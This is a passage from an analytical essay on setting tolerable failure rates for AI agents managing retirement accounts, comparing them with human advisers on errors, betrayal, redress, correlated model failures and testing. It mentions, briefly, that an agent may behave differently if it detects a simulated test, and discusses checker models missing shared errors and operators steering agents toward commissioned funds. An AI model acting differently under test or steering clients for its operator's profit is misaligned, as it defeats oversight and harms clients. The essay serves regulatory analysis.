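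Logs could make compensation much better than it is for clients of human advisers. Once an operator knows that its agent has overcharged people, it can search the records, list everyone affected and credit each account without waiting for complaints. This would help most with losses too small for a lawyer to take on, because a program can calculate each refund at almost no cost. The operator would have to be willing to search, or a regulator would have to require it.

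### Which differences favour which agent

Most of the AI agent's advantages depend on its operator keeping logs, letting outsiders examine them and paying compensation for the failures they find. Most of the human agent's advantages already exist, though they are weaker in practice than in theory.

| Difference | Human agent | AI agent | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unauthorised acts | Often depends on the client reading her statement | Software can check every action on the same day | AI agent, if someone runs the checks |
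| Finding slanted advice | One adviser makes too few recommendations to show a small bias | Thousands of recommendations and re-runs can show it | AI agent, if reviewers have access |
| Failures found in the first year | Complaints about earlier years are still arriving | No earlier years, so few complaints | Neither, but it makes a new AI agent look safer |
| Independent colleagues | Honest advisers may leave a bad firm | Copies of a model share its faults | Human agent |
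| Deterrence | Advisers can lose pay, licences and liberty | No good evidence that penalties deter a model, though they can deter its operator | Human agent |
| Removal | Many offenders stay, return or keep selling insurance | The operator can withdraw every copy at once | AI agent |
| Repair | One adviser at a time | Every copy at once, though perhaps only in part | AI agent |
| Spread of one mistake | Usually limited to one adviser's clients | Can reach every client | Human agent |
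| Identifying the victims | Clients usually have to complain | Logs can identify everyone affected | AI agent, if the operator searches |
| Payment | Arbitration or a compensation scheme for some clients | Depends on the operator, the contract and the insurance | Human agent, unless a licensed and well-insured firm stands behind the AI agent |

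## Choosing which human standard to apply

An AI agent can be better than one human adviser and worse than another, so whether it is acceptable depends on which humans it has to match. Suppose the woman with $400,000 is considering an AI agent that harms 0.6% of its clients a year through error and 0.2% through betrayal. These figures and the ones in the table are hypothetical, and reviewers count failures the same way for everyone.

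| Standard | Clients harmed by error in a year | Clients harmed by betrayal in a year | Verdict on the AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average adviser | 0.8% | 0.6% | Passes on both |
| The adviser she would otherwise hire | 0.8% | 0.1% | Passes on error, fails on betrayal |
| Advisers at the best firms | 0.3% | 0.1% | Fails on both |
| The conduct the law requires | Only errors that reasonable care would not prevent | None | Fails on betrayal; for error, it depends how the mistakes happened |
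| No agent at all | 3.0% (her own mistakes) | None | Far fewer failures overall, but some betrayal where there was none |

The average adviser is the easiest of these standards to measure, but for the client's own decision the right comparison is the adviser she would otherwise hire, because it shows whether switching would leave her better or worse off. In the example, that adviser was recommended by a friend, has a clean record and is more loyal than most. If her only realistic choice were a branch full of past offenders, the same AI agent would pass easily. Real advisers differ this much too, and past offenders are the riskiest.

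The record of the best firms shows what people can achieve with careful hiring and supervision. It is a sensible target for a developer, but if a regulator made it the minimum standard, consistency would require closing most human firms as well.

Nobody can betray a client who has no agent, so any agent, human or AI, does worse on betrayal than the last standard. Having no agent can also be a better option than it sounds. Feng and colleagues put the average cost of an advised portfolio at about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than a comparable lifecycle fund. Such a fund moves a saver's money from shares into safer assets as she nears retirement, which is most of what the woman wanted from an adviser. On $400,000 the difference in cost is about $6,000 a year, and an AI agent that charged as much as an adviser would have to be worth that much more to her than the fund.

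A regulator decides for many clients at once, and they would be giving up different alternatives. Suppose that of every 100 people who take up the AI agent, 60 had no adviser before, 30 had an average one and 10 used one of the best firms. Their previous failure rates, weighted by those shares, were:

error: 0.60 × 3.0% + 0.30 × 0.8% + 0.10 × 0.3% = 2.07%

betrayal: 0.60 × 0% + 0.30 × 0.6% + 0.10 × 0.1% = 0.19%

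If 10,000 such clients used the AI agent instead of human agents, each year they would suffer 147 fewer errors but one more betrayal. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a betrayal is than an error.

### Driverless cars as a precedent

The argument for using the human average is that clients stay with human advisers if a regulator bans the AI agent. In the example, the average adviser harms 1.4% of clients a year and the AI agent harms 0.8%. If a ban keeps 10,000 clients with average advisers, 60 more of them are harmed each year than if they had used the agent. Waiting for a perfect agent causes the same extra harm each year until the wait ends.

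Regulators have already faced this choice with driverless cars. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over more than 220 million miles. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 94% fewer with a serious or fatal injury, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, reached a similar result. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

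Waymo's safety advantage depends on which human drivers it is compared with. IIHS found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, but the difference ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the safety gain is smaller for a passenger whose alternative is a sober taxi driver.

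The public seems to want self-driving cars to be about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, according to a *Risk Analysis* study that asked people what level of risk they would accept (described in Claims Journal, 2018). Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes leaves 18% of them, which makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe (1 / 0.18), so by this measure they meet the public's standard.

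When YouGov polled 1,002 American adults in August 2025, 78% said they would still choose a taxi with a human driver if cost and convenience were equal, and 9% would choose a driverless one. More than half said they wouldn't be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. Many of them may not have known the safety record, and people can prefer a human driver without wanting to ban driverless taxis. Still, the number people give in a survey looks like a poor guide to what they will accept, and it would make a bad rule. A regulator who demanded a fourfold improvement on the average adviser would set the limit at 0.35% and reject the AI agent in the example, although it causes little more than half as much harm as the advisers it would replace.

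The analogy with cars has limits. Quartz (2026) points out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and an AI agent with a good record on ordinary accounts may likewise do badly on unusual ones. The worst crashes are also rare. Over about 271 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo's safety page lists 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies roughly three crashes instead of 58.

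A more important difference is that crashes are hard to hide. A passenger with a broken arm knows about it at once, whereas the client in an overpriced fund may never find out. Waymo also loses money and reputation when one of its cars crashes, so it shares the passenger's interest in avoiding crashes, while a company that steers clients into its own fund profits from doing so. The nearest equivalent on the road would be a driverless taxi that took a longer route to raise the fare, which injury statistics would not reveal. The precedent is therefore good evidence for accepting an AI agent that makes fewer errors than people do, but it has little bearing on betrayal.

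### Whether anyone accepted the human rate

Regulators and clients let human advisers work, but it is hard to believe that they have thereby accepted the rate at which advisers betray clients, as the yardstick argument implies. Most of the entries behind the recorded misconduct rate of 0.60% a year exist because a client, an employer or a regulator objected to something. The rate reflects what enforcement failed to prevent, not a level that regulators and clients decided was right.

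Fiduciary law also treats incompetence and disloyalty differently. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, describes the duty of care as a duty to bring competent and informed judgment to decisions. Competence is judged by comparison with other people, so an adviser who made a mistake can try to show that a competent colleague might have made it too. The duty of loyalty involves no such comparison, so an adviser who hid a conflict of interest from a client cannot defend himself by showing that he does so less often than average. In Lange's example, a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits is in breach even if the venture succeeds and the beneficiaries gain.

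An AI agent's operator could also deliberately betray clients up to the tolerated rate. Thousands of separate advisers don't coordinate their disloyalty, but one company controls everything its AI agent does. If a regulator set the limit at the invented firm's 0.56% betrayal rate, an operator with 8,000 clients could earn an extra $180,000 a year within the rules by steering 45 of them into a fund that pays it an extra $4,000 for each.

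However, society does tolerate some betrayal in practice, whatever the law says about loyalty. Legislators could pay for many more inspectors but choose not to, knowing that some advisers will cheat as a result. In *Moral heuristics*, Sunstein (2005) offers a way to test this tolerance. He argues that the appropriate level of wrongs such as theft and assault is zero, in the sense that we would want to eliminate them if money for enforcement were unlimited.

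If Sunstein is right, people put up with the remaining betrayals because stopping them costs too much, and they should become less tolerant as prevention gets cheaper. Suppose a regulator would have to spend $20,000 on inspections to stop one adviser from putting one client into a fund that costs her an extra $4,000 a year. The regulator may reasonably spend the money on something else. With an AI agent, the operator might prevent the same betrayal for all 8,000 clients by deleting an instruction that favours the fund. The reply shows that enforcing a limit of zero may be too expensive, but it gives no reason to allow an AI agent the human rate of betrayal when preventing its betrayals costs far less.

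### Experiments on betrayal aversion

The woman loses the same $4,000 whether the cause is an error or a betrayal, so a stricter limit for betrayal needs justification. One possible justification is betrayal aversion, people's tendency to dislike a risk more when it comes from someone or something they trusted.

In a 2003 experiment by Koehler and Gershoff, which Sunstein describes in detail, participants chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, the driver of Car A had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. The driver of Car B had a 1% chance of dying from the impact, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag as it inflated. More than two-thirds chose Car A and so accepted almost twice the risk of death. When the choice was simply between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, people took the lower one, so the preference for Car A did not come from misunderstanding the numbers.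 Similar experiments involved vaccines and smoke alarms.

Choosing Car A makes sense only if death by airbag is more than 100 times as bad as death by impact, because the choice avoids a 0.01% risk of the former but adds a 1% risk of the latter.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, measured the attitude with money in an experiment on 145 students. A player could take a certain $10 or leave the outcome to a stranger. A trustworthy stranger would give each of them $15, while a disloyal one would keep $22 and leave the player $8. Before learning the stranger's choice, the player stated the lowest chance of trustworthiness at which he would take the risk. A second group faced the same payments for themselves and another person, but a draw of coloured marbles decided the outcome. Marbles also decided the outcome for a third group, with no second person involved.

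A player who cared only about average winnings would accept any chance above 29%. When the marbles decided, players wanted at least a 32% chance on average if a second person shared the outcome, and 37% if they played alone. When a stranger decided, they wanted at least 54%. Their caution was reasonable, because only nine of the 31 strangers chose the fair split.

These answers imply a rough exchange rate between betrayal and bad luck. At the lowest chance *p* that a player will accept, the possible gain and the possible loss balance:

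p × gain = (1 − p) × loss, so loss / gain = p / (1 − p)

The marbles game with a second person gives 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47, and the game with the stranger gives 0.54 / 0.46 = 1.17. The gain was the same in both games, so the average player treated a loss through betrayal as about 2.5 times as bad (1.17 / 0.47) as the same loss through bad luck.

Part of that difference may have arisen because players disliked giving up control or making the effort to judge a stranger, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser discuss both possibilities. They prefer betrayal as the explanation because other experiments have found that employers will pay to punish workers who exploit their trust, which a dislike of losing control would not explain. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) found the same general pattern in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman.

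A later experiment suggests a much smaller effect. Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, had 56 students play both versions of the game and told them that the odds in both came from the same group of people. About 45% demanded better odds from a person than from chance, 32% did the reverse, and the rest made no distinction. On average, the students demanded odds of 53.5% from a person and 49.4% from chance, which by the same calculation makes a betrayal only about 1.2 times as bad as bad luck. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (2020) notes that people feel uneasy about signalling distrust and may trust a stranger for that reason, which may work against betrayal aversion.

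Weights of 1.2, 2.5 and more than 100 vary too much to be plausible measurements of one stable attitude. The experiments show that many people dislike betrayal for reasons beyond the money they lose, but the results do not provide a weight that a regulator could safely copy when setting a limit.

### Whether betrayal deserves a stricter limit

Sunstein thinks that people in the airbag experiment were applying a sensible rule, "Punish, and do not reward, betrayals of trust", where it does not work, since an airbag isn't a babysitter or a security guard. In his view, anyone who wants to survive a crash should choose the car with the lower total risk. In a reply printed with Sunstein's article, Koehler and Gershoff answer that an airbag that kills somebody does further damage, because the victim's family and friends may stop trusting car makers and safety agencies. They accept that it would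 be unreasonable to avoid betrayal no matter what else is lost, but see nothing irrational in giving something up to avoid it.

The two sides agree about human agents. A guard who robs the shop he is paid to protect also damages the owner's trust in other guards, so his crime does more harm than the same theft by a stranger. Similarly, a client who learns that her adviser cheated her may keep her savings in cash for years. People also care about motive. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2010), in *Breach Is For Suckers*, argue that people often see breach of contract as a form of exploitation, and cite earlier experiments in which people judged someone who broke a contract for profit differently from someone who broke it to avoid a loss.

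Strictness also changes how agents behave. Aimone and Houser (2011) found that groups with betrayal-averse members achieved more reciprocity. Aimone and colleagues describe a related experiment in which people betrayed others more often when the victims would not find out, apparently because they no longer expected to hurt anyone's feelings. That motive may not apply to an AI model, but the company behind it will respond if clients and regulators refuse to deal with disloyal agents.

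These reasons, along with the difficulty of detecting betrayal, are good grounds for setting a lower limit for betrayal than for equally costly errors, but not for preventing betrayal regardless of the harm that causes. Aimone and colleagues also cite experiments in which people in the role of managers often spent more on preventing betrayal than it could have cost them. A regulator would make a similar mistake by forbidding any increase in betrayal for any group of clients. In the earlier example, that rule would block the AI agent because of one extra betrayal among 10,000 clients, who would then suffer 147 more errors a year. If betrayals and errors cause losses of similar size, the agent is worth having even if a betrayal counts 100 times as much as an error.

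That argument assumes that clients cannot have the agent without the betrayals. If the operator could prevent the betrayals by giving up a commission, the regulator should insist on that before accepting any trade-off.

### When the provider is the disloyal party

Researchers disagree about whether betrayal requires intent. According to Aimone and colleagues, some use the word only for deliberate acts of self-interest, while others, including Koehler and Gershoff, apply it to objects that cause the harm they are meant to prevent. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022), a survey experiment with 888 Americans, found that more than a third of participants were averse to betrayal by a vaccine, and that this aversion lowered acceptance by 8% to 26%.

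However, Koehler and Gershoff (2011) found in *Safety First?* that this reaction weakened when the product failed to act instead of causing harm directly, and when people were choosing for somebody else. A client might therefore mind less if her AI agent failed to mention a cheaper fund than if it moved her money into an expensive one, even though the cost is the same. A regulator choosing for clients may also feel less strongly about betrayal than the clients do.

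None of these experiments involved an AI agent that handles money, but the marble game suggests an analogy. An agent that misreads a list of funds is like the marbles, because nobody chose the bad outcome or gained from it. If the agent picks a fund because its operator told it to favour that fund, the operator is like the stranger who keeps $22.

In a 2026 paper, Erickson answers the objection that a tool cannot owe anyone loyalty by arguing that the duty can rest on the companies that design and deploy the AI agent. Lange, also writing in 2026, gives a fuller argument for placing the duty on the developer. The developer controls how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes, and users cannot inspect any of this. The developer also designs the assistant to present itself as acting for the user, and invites her to rely on it. Lange argues that this amounts to an undertaking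 to serve her interests, which creates a fiduciary relationship even if the terms of service deny it.

When several companies are involved in one AI agent, Lange assigns each company duties according to what it controls. The brokerage is disloyal to the woman if it writes instructions that favour funds from which it earns a commission, and the developer is disloyal to her if it trained the model to favour its partners' products. If the model learned a harmful preference by accident, and the developer had records that could have revealed it but never checked them, Lange would call that a breach of the duty of care, because a fiduciary must find out what competent judgment requires it to know.

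Lange says a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that it does not affect decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for revenue from those who design the agent's behaviour. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. Lange thinks neutralising a conflict is harder with AI assistants than with human advisers, whose commission is separate from their advice, because a developer may train its model directly to increase a measure of user engagement. This may overstate the difference. The Canadian advisers bought expensive funds for themselves, which suggests that a business model and sincere beliefs can be hard to separate in people too.

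Erickson is more willing to rely on disclosure. A platform funded by payday lenders, for example, would have to disclose that funding to a user who asked about small-business loans. If a conflict of interest was serious enough, the agent could decline to answer. The Indian insurance agents moved to products with hidden commissions, which is a reason to doubt that disclosure is enough.

Both papers argue that companies should owe their users more than current law requires. Lange acknowledges that some scholars see fiduciary duties as only standard contract terms, and that critics of similar proposals for online platforms fear the fiduciary label would displace stronger regulation. He also leaves open who would owe the duty if the woman downloaded a model and ran it on her own computer.

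If Lange is right, counting harmed clients undercounts breaches. Like the trustee who profits from her own investment, an operator that rewards its agent for selling the operator's own fund has failed every client whose account the agent manages, including those for whom the fund was a good choice. Anyone setting a tolerable rate should therefore identify the conflicts the provider could remove, and require it to remove them, before choosing a numerical limit for the betrayals that remain. This is necessary even if the measured rate is low. If the operator still earns $4,000 each time the agent picks the expensive fund, a betrayal rate of 0.2% this year is weak evidence about next year's rate, because the operator can change the agent at any time and has a financial reason to do so.

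## Calculating a tolerable rate and testing an agent against it

Suppose that an AI agent manages retirement accounts for a million people, including the woman with $400,000. Its operator has removed the conflicts of interest that it could, and a regulator has to decide how many of the remaining failures to tolerate. The regulator starts with the recorded misconduct rate for American advisers, 0.60% a year, and needs nine more numbers, most of which nobody has measured.

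| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human advisers with a new misconduct entry | 0.60% a year | Measured in the United States, 2005 to 2015 |
| Human failures that anyone discovers | 1/3 | Measured for fraud at large companies, not for advisers |
| Clients per human adviser | 100 | Measured in Australia |
| Clients harmed in each human case | 1 | Assumed |
| Loss per harmed client | $40,000 | Assumed to equal the median American settlement |
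| Share of a discovered loss that human advisers' clients recover | 50% | Assumed |
| Share of human cases that are betrayals | 1/3 | Assumed; the American register fits anything from about 10% to 55% |
| AI agent's failures that reviewers discover | 90% | Assumed |
| Share of a discovered loss that the AI agent's operator repays | 90% | Assumed |
| AI agent's clients | 1 million | Assumed |

### From advisers to clients

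The human rate counts advisers, but an AI agent's failures are easier to count per client-year, which is one client served for one year. The conversion is:

failures per client-year = failures per adviser-year × clients harmed per case / clients per adviser

Dividing 0.60% by the detection share of one-third gives 1.8% of advisers a year. With 100 clients per adviser and one client harmed in each case, the human rate is:

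1.8% × 1 / 100 = 0.018%, or 18 per 100,000 client-years

An AI agent with a million clients would harm 180 of them each year if it failed at the human rate. Given the confidence interval that Dyck and colleagues reported for the detection share, the human rate could be anywhere between 13 and 25 per 100,000.

The figure of 100 clients is realistic for Australia. Adviser Ratings' *2025 Australian Financial Advice Landscape* (2025) reports that the typical adviser has just over 100 clients a year. Money Management's *Balancing client fees and operating costs to avoid the ‘58% club’* reports an average of 101 recurring clients and 30 one-off clients. The one-off clients are best left out because someone who buys a single piece of advice is not in the adviser's care for a full year. Including them would lower the human rate to about 14 per 100,000.

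American advisers may have more clients. The Investment Adviser Association's *Industry Statistics* (2026) counts 73.7 million clients of American investment advisers in 2025, and FINRA (2026) counts 331,802 people registered as both brokers and investment advisers. Dividing the first number by the second gives 222 clients per adviser, which is too high because FINRA's count leaves out people registered only as advisers.

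A second calculation avoids the problem. If 1.8% of FINRA's 639,723 registered people harm one client each, there are about 11,500 cases a year, or about 16 per 100,000 across 73.7 million clients. The two groups don't match exactly, since some brokers' customers are not advisory clients, but the result is close enough to the original figure of 18 to keep it.

The number of clients harmed per case affects the human rate much more. If each case harmed five clients, the rate would be 90 per 100,000. In the first example, one disloyal adviser at the invented firm harmed 45. The calculation assumes one client per case, the lowest possible number, which gives the AI agent the strictest limit. An operator that wants a looser limit should have to produce evidence for a higher number.

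### Allowing for redress

A failure costs the client less if somebody discovers it and pays her back. Her average loss after compensation is:

uncompensated loss per client-year = p × s × (1 − d × c)

Here p is the failure rate, s is the loss from each failure, d is the detection share and c is the fraction of a discovered loss that she recovers. For human advisers in the example:

0.00018 × $40,000 × (1 − 1/3 × 0.5) = $6.00

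The $40,000 is the median settlement that Egan and colleagues found, not a measured loss, so both s and c are guesses.

Setting the AI agent's uncompensated loss equal to the human one and solving for its failure rate gives:

AI rate = human rate × [human s × (1 − human d × c)] / [AI s × (1 − AI d × c)]

If both kinds of failure cost $40,000, the losses cancel:

18 × (1 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.81) = 18 × 4.4 = 79 per 100,000

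The AI agent could therefore fail about 4.4 times as often as human advisers without costing clients more on average. Of every 79 clients it harmed, about 71 would get 90% of their money back and 8 would never find out. Of every 18 clients harmed by human advisers, 6 would get half of their money back and 12 would never find out.

This larger allowance disappears quickly if the operator finds or repays less.

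| AI failures discovered | Share of discovered loss repaid | Compared with the human rate | Limit per 100,000 client-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 4.4 times | 79 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.5 times | 27 |
| 33% | 90% | 1.2 times | 21 |
| Any share | None | 0.83 times | 15 |

The assumption about human compensation has less effect, because clients never discover most human failures. The AI agent could fail 5.3 times as often as human advisers if they repaid nothing, and 3.5 times as often if they repaid every discovered loss in full.

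The regulator should use the detection and repaid shares the operator has achieved, because an operator will be tempted to promise 90% for both. Reviewers can measure the detection share by planting known failures in the agent's records, and the repaid share by following a sample of discovered cases until the money arrives. The last row of the table is the safe choice until those results exist.

### Why betrayal should not get the looser limit

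In the example, the human rate of 18 consists of 12 errors and 6 betrayals. Multiplying both by 4.4 would allow the AI agent 53 errors and 26 betrayals per 100,000 client-years.

This is reasonable for errors, because the operator gains nothing from them and a client who quickly gets most of her money back has suffered less than one who gets none back.

For betrayals, the same adjustment gives the operator a perverse incentive, because the more it refunds, the more clients it could cheat within the rules. Suppose it gains whatever its clients lose. With a million clients, 263 betrayals of $40,000 each bring in $10.5 million. The operator repays 81% of that and keeps $2 million. Under the human limit of 60 betrayals per million clients, it would keep about $460,000.

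The assumed detection share is also least reliable for betrayals, because slanted advice is hard to find and the operator controls the records. If reviewers found only a third of the betrayals, the correct multiple would be 1.2 instead of 4.4, and the regulator might not learn this for years.

A strict limit can be justified even if an agent's generous refunds leave clients no worse off than a human adviser would. The operator can usually prevent the betrayals, so the limit doesn't force clients to give up the agent.

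The regulator in the example therefore allows 53 errors but only 6 betrayals per 100,000 client-years. If the operator had offered no compensation, the multiple of 0.83 would have applied to both limits, because poor redress is a reason to tighten either one.

### A bias too small to count as a failure

These two limits cover only failures large enough for a reviewer to count. Suppose the agent puts every client in a fund that charges 0.1% a year too much. The woman loses $400 a year, and no reviewer would call her file a serious failure. But if the other accounts are as large as hers, the average client loses 67 times the $6 lost through human misconduct in the example.

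A limit on the average loss addresses hidden bias. To measure that loss, the operator re-runs a sample of decisions with its commercial interest removed and calculates how much more clients pay when the interest is present. One defensible limit is the same $6 a year, so that hidden bias can't cost clients more than the failures that reviewers count. Human advisers would probably not meet this limit, but an operator can remove a commission from its software more easily than a regulator can remove commissions from a whole profession.

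Differences between clients determine how large the sample must be. If the extra cost varies from client to client with a standard deviation of $500 (another assumption), and the average in the sample is zero, showing with 95% confidence that the true average is below $6 takes:

(1.645 × $500 / $6)² ≈ 18,800 clients

### When every copy fails together

None of these limits deals with correlated failure, when many agents fail at once. If 650,000 independent advisers each have a 0.6% chance of offending in a year, the expected number of offenders is 3,900, with a standard deviation of:

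√(650,000 × 0.006 × 0.994) ≈ 62

In about two years out of three, the number would be within 62 of 3,900. Real advisers are less independent than this, as the jump in recorded misconduct in 2008 suggests.

Now suppose one AI model replaces all the advisers and has a 0.6% chance each year of failing every client. For an equal comparison, assume a human offender also harms all 100 of his clients.

| | Independent advisers | One shared model |
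|---|---|---|
| Average number of clients harmed a year | 390,000 | 390,000 |
| Clients harmed in a typical year | About 390,000 | 0 |
| Clients harmed in the worst year out of about 167 | Slightly over 400,000 | 65 million |

Using several models from different companies helps only if the models fail on different occasions, and recent research suggests that they often fail together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when chance would give 33%. The more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A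 majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

The benefit of adding models also shrinks quickly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

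9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Human annotators also shared errors, but scored 5.8 on the same measure.

A regulator cannot safely calculate the risk of a general failure from the correlation between each pair of models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that two groups of models can have identical pairwise correlations and still differ in how often every member fails. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), although a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

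The studies used exam-style questions, some of which may have been unusually hard or ambiguous. An AI agent that moves money may also fail for reasons unrelated to what its model knows, such as losing its connection to a market. The studies are therefore better evidence that models share blind spots than of how often all AI agents would fail clients on the same day.

### When one model checks another

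Shared errors also affect the redress calculation, since an operator may plan to find 90% of failures by having a second model check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both models fail on the same case:

both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If each model fails in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both fail in 0.01% of cases, so the checker catches 99% of the agent's failures. With a correlation of 0.26, both fail in 0.27% of cases and the checker catches only 73%. In the example, that would cut the multiple for errors from 4.4 to 2.4 and the error limit from 53 to 29.

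The value of 0.26 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from different families when they read each model's judgement of a factual claim from its internal activity. For pairs from the same family, it was 0.36. Choosing a checker from another family made little difference to how often both models accepted a false claim. With one way of reading the models, this happened for 8.9% of false claims in pairs from different families and 9.8% in pairs from the same family. With another, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The models made so many errors that about half of their shared errors would have occurred by chance.

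With error rates near 1%, nearly all the overlap comes from correlation, so a checker from another model family might help more. But Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more errors, which suggests it might help less. An operator should measure the overlap on its own agent's failures rather than use a figure from a study of factual claims.

### A cap on the worst case

Because nobody can reliably calculate the chance that all copies fail together, it is safer to limit the damage if they do. The largest immediate loss is:

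clients reached × most the agent can move per client per day × days until discovery

Suppose the agent can move at most 5% of an account a day without the client's approval, and the operator's monitors notice an obvious failure within two days. The woman could lose at most $40,000. If the operator has $200 million in insurance and spare capital, and other accounts are as large as hers, it can fully compensate 5,000 clients, so no new version or instruction should reach more clients than that until the monitors have had time to catch a serious fault.

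A fault could also stay hidden until an unusual day in the market, then affect all million clients at once because they use the same version. The operator therefore also needs a limit on the whole service, such as a program that stops the agent once unapproved transfers reach $200 million. Clients may then be unable to sell in a falling market. Daily limits also don't prevent an expensive fund from draining an account over ten years, so the limit on average loss has to cover that case.

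Harm to 5,000 clients would still be 28 times what human advisers cause in an average year at the example's rate of 180 per million. The cap ensures that the operator can pay for the harm done on its worst day, and a regulator could reasonably choose a smaller cap.

Separate caps for each operator are not enough if several operators use the same model. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommends tracking how many institutions share a model, how much money their agents can move and how quickly, and how long it takes to contain or reverse a mistake. AIUC sells insurance for AI, so it stands to gain from such assessments, but the information would be useful to any regulator. Given Kohli's result, it would be unwise to treat even nine operators with nine different models as nine separate risks.

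### How much clean experience is enough

Once the regulator has set its limits, it needs evidence that the agent meets them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent client-years is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so after n clean client-years:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A limit of 1% requires 299 trials without a failure. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses the same rule to plan tests of AI agents and also arrives at a few hundred runs.

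The limits for retirement accounts are much lower. Showing that an agent's total failure rate is below 18 per 100,000 takes about 16,700 client-years without a failure. Showing that it meets the separate limits in the example takes about 5,700 client-years without an error and 50,000 without a betrayal.

A test of 520 prompts, the size of one well-known safety benchmark, is far too small to show that an agent's failure rate is below 18 per 100,000. An agent with exactly that rate would complete all 520 trials without a failure 91% of the time.

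A client-year should count as clean only if reviewers checked the account and found no failures, because an absence of complaints in the first year is weak evidence. If reviewers catch 90% of failures, the number of clean client-years required rises from 16,700 to about 18,500. At 20 decisions per client per year, reviewers would have to check about 370,000 decisions.

The cap on the worst case slows testing. A million clients produce 16,700 client-years in six days, but a pilot limited to 5,000 clients needs more than three years to produce them, and ten years to test the betrayal limit. The regulator can't have both a small pilot and complete proof before launch. A sensible compromise is to let the operator add clients in stages, if each stage passes its review, and to run the new version on past clients' records with no real money at stake. Simulated client-years are easy to produce, although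 the agent may behave differently if it detects the simulation.

### What one failure does to the test

The regulator needs more data if the agent fails once, though one failure does not prove that the agent exceeds the limit. The table shows how many client-years the regulator needs to establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 18 per 100,000. The last column gives the chance that an agent with a true rate of 6 per 100,000 would pass.

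| Failures allowed | Upper bound | Client-years needed | Chance that the good agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 16,700 | 37% |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 26,400 | 53% |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 35,000 | 65% |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 43,100 | 74% |

*CORE-RL* (2026) calculated similar requirements for software that controls a simulated robot. Certifying a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence required 45 trials if none failed, 77 if one failed, or 105 if two failed.

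A test that allows no failures needs the fewest client-years, but it has an almost two-in-three chance of rejecting an agent whose failure rate is a third of the limit. The regulator should choose a row before the test begins. If the operator plans for 16,700 client-years but extends the test to 26,400 after finding one failure, an agent exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Further extensions raise that chance again.

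A failure also provides information that the count leaves out. Kaur points out that reproducing a harmful result proves the model is capable of it, while no number of clean trials can prove that it isn't. If the agent moved one client's savings into a fund because the operator profits from it, investigators should check the logs for every similar client before treating the case as one failure in 26,400.

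### Trials that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that each client-year is a separate test. But clients often resemble each other, and some models base a portfolio almost entirely on a client's stated tolerance for risk, so thousands of accounts may amount to nearly the same test. The formula that Kohli used for models gives a rough correction for groups of m similar clients:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

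If the 16,700 client-years come from 167 groups of 100 similar clients, and failures within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of trials is about 1,530. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 18 to 196 per 100,000, so the agent falls far short of passing.

The length of the test also matters. Six days with a million clients contain about as many client-years as a year with 16,700 clients, but the six days may include no market crash, no tax deadline and hardly any retirements. A flaw that appears only in a crash could then go unnoticed, however many accounts the agent managed.

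When a failure of the shared model affects every client at once, each year of the model's use counts as only one independent trial. Proving that the yearly chance of such a failure is below 0.6% would take 500 years without one. Testing can't provide that evidence, so the regulator has to rely on the cap on the worst case.

### What an update does to the evidence

A new version of the model may behave differently, so strictly speaking its count starts again from zero. An operator that updated its agent monthly and repeated the full test each time would need 200,000 clients under review to collect 16,700 client-years in a month.

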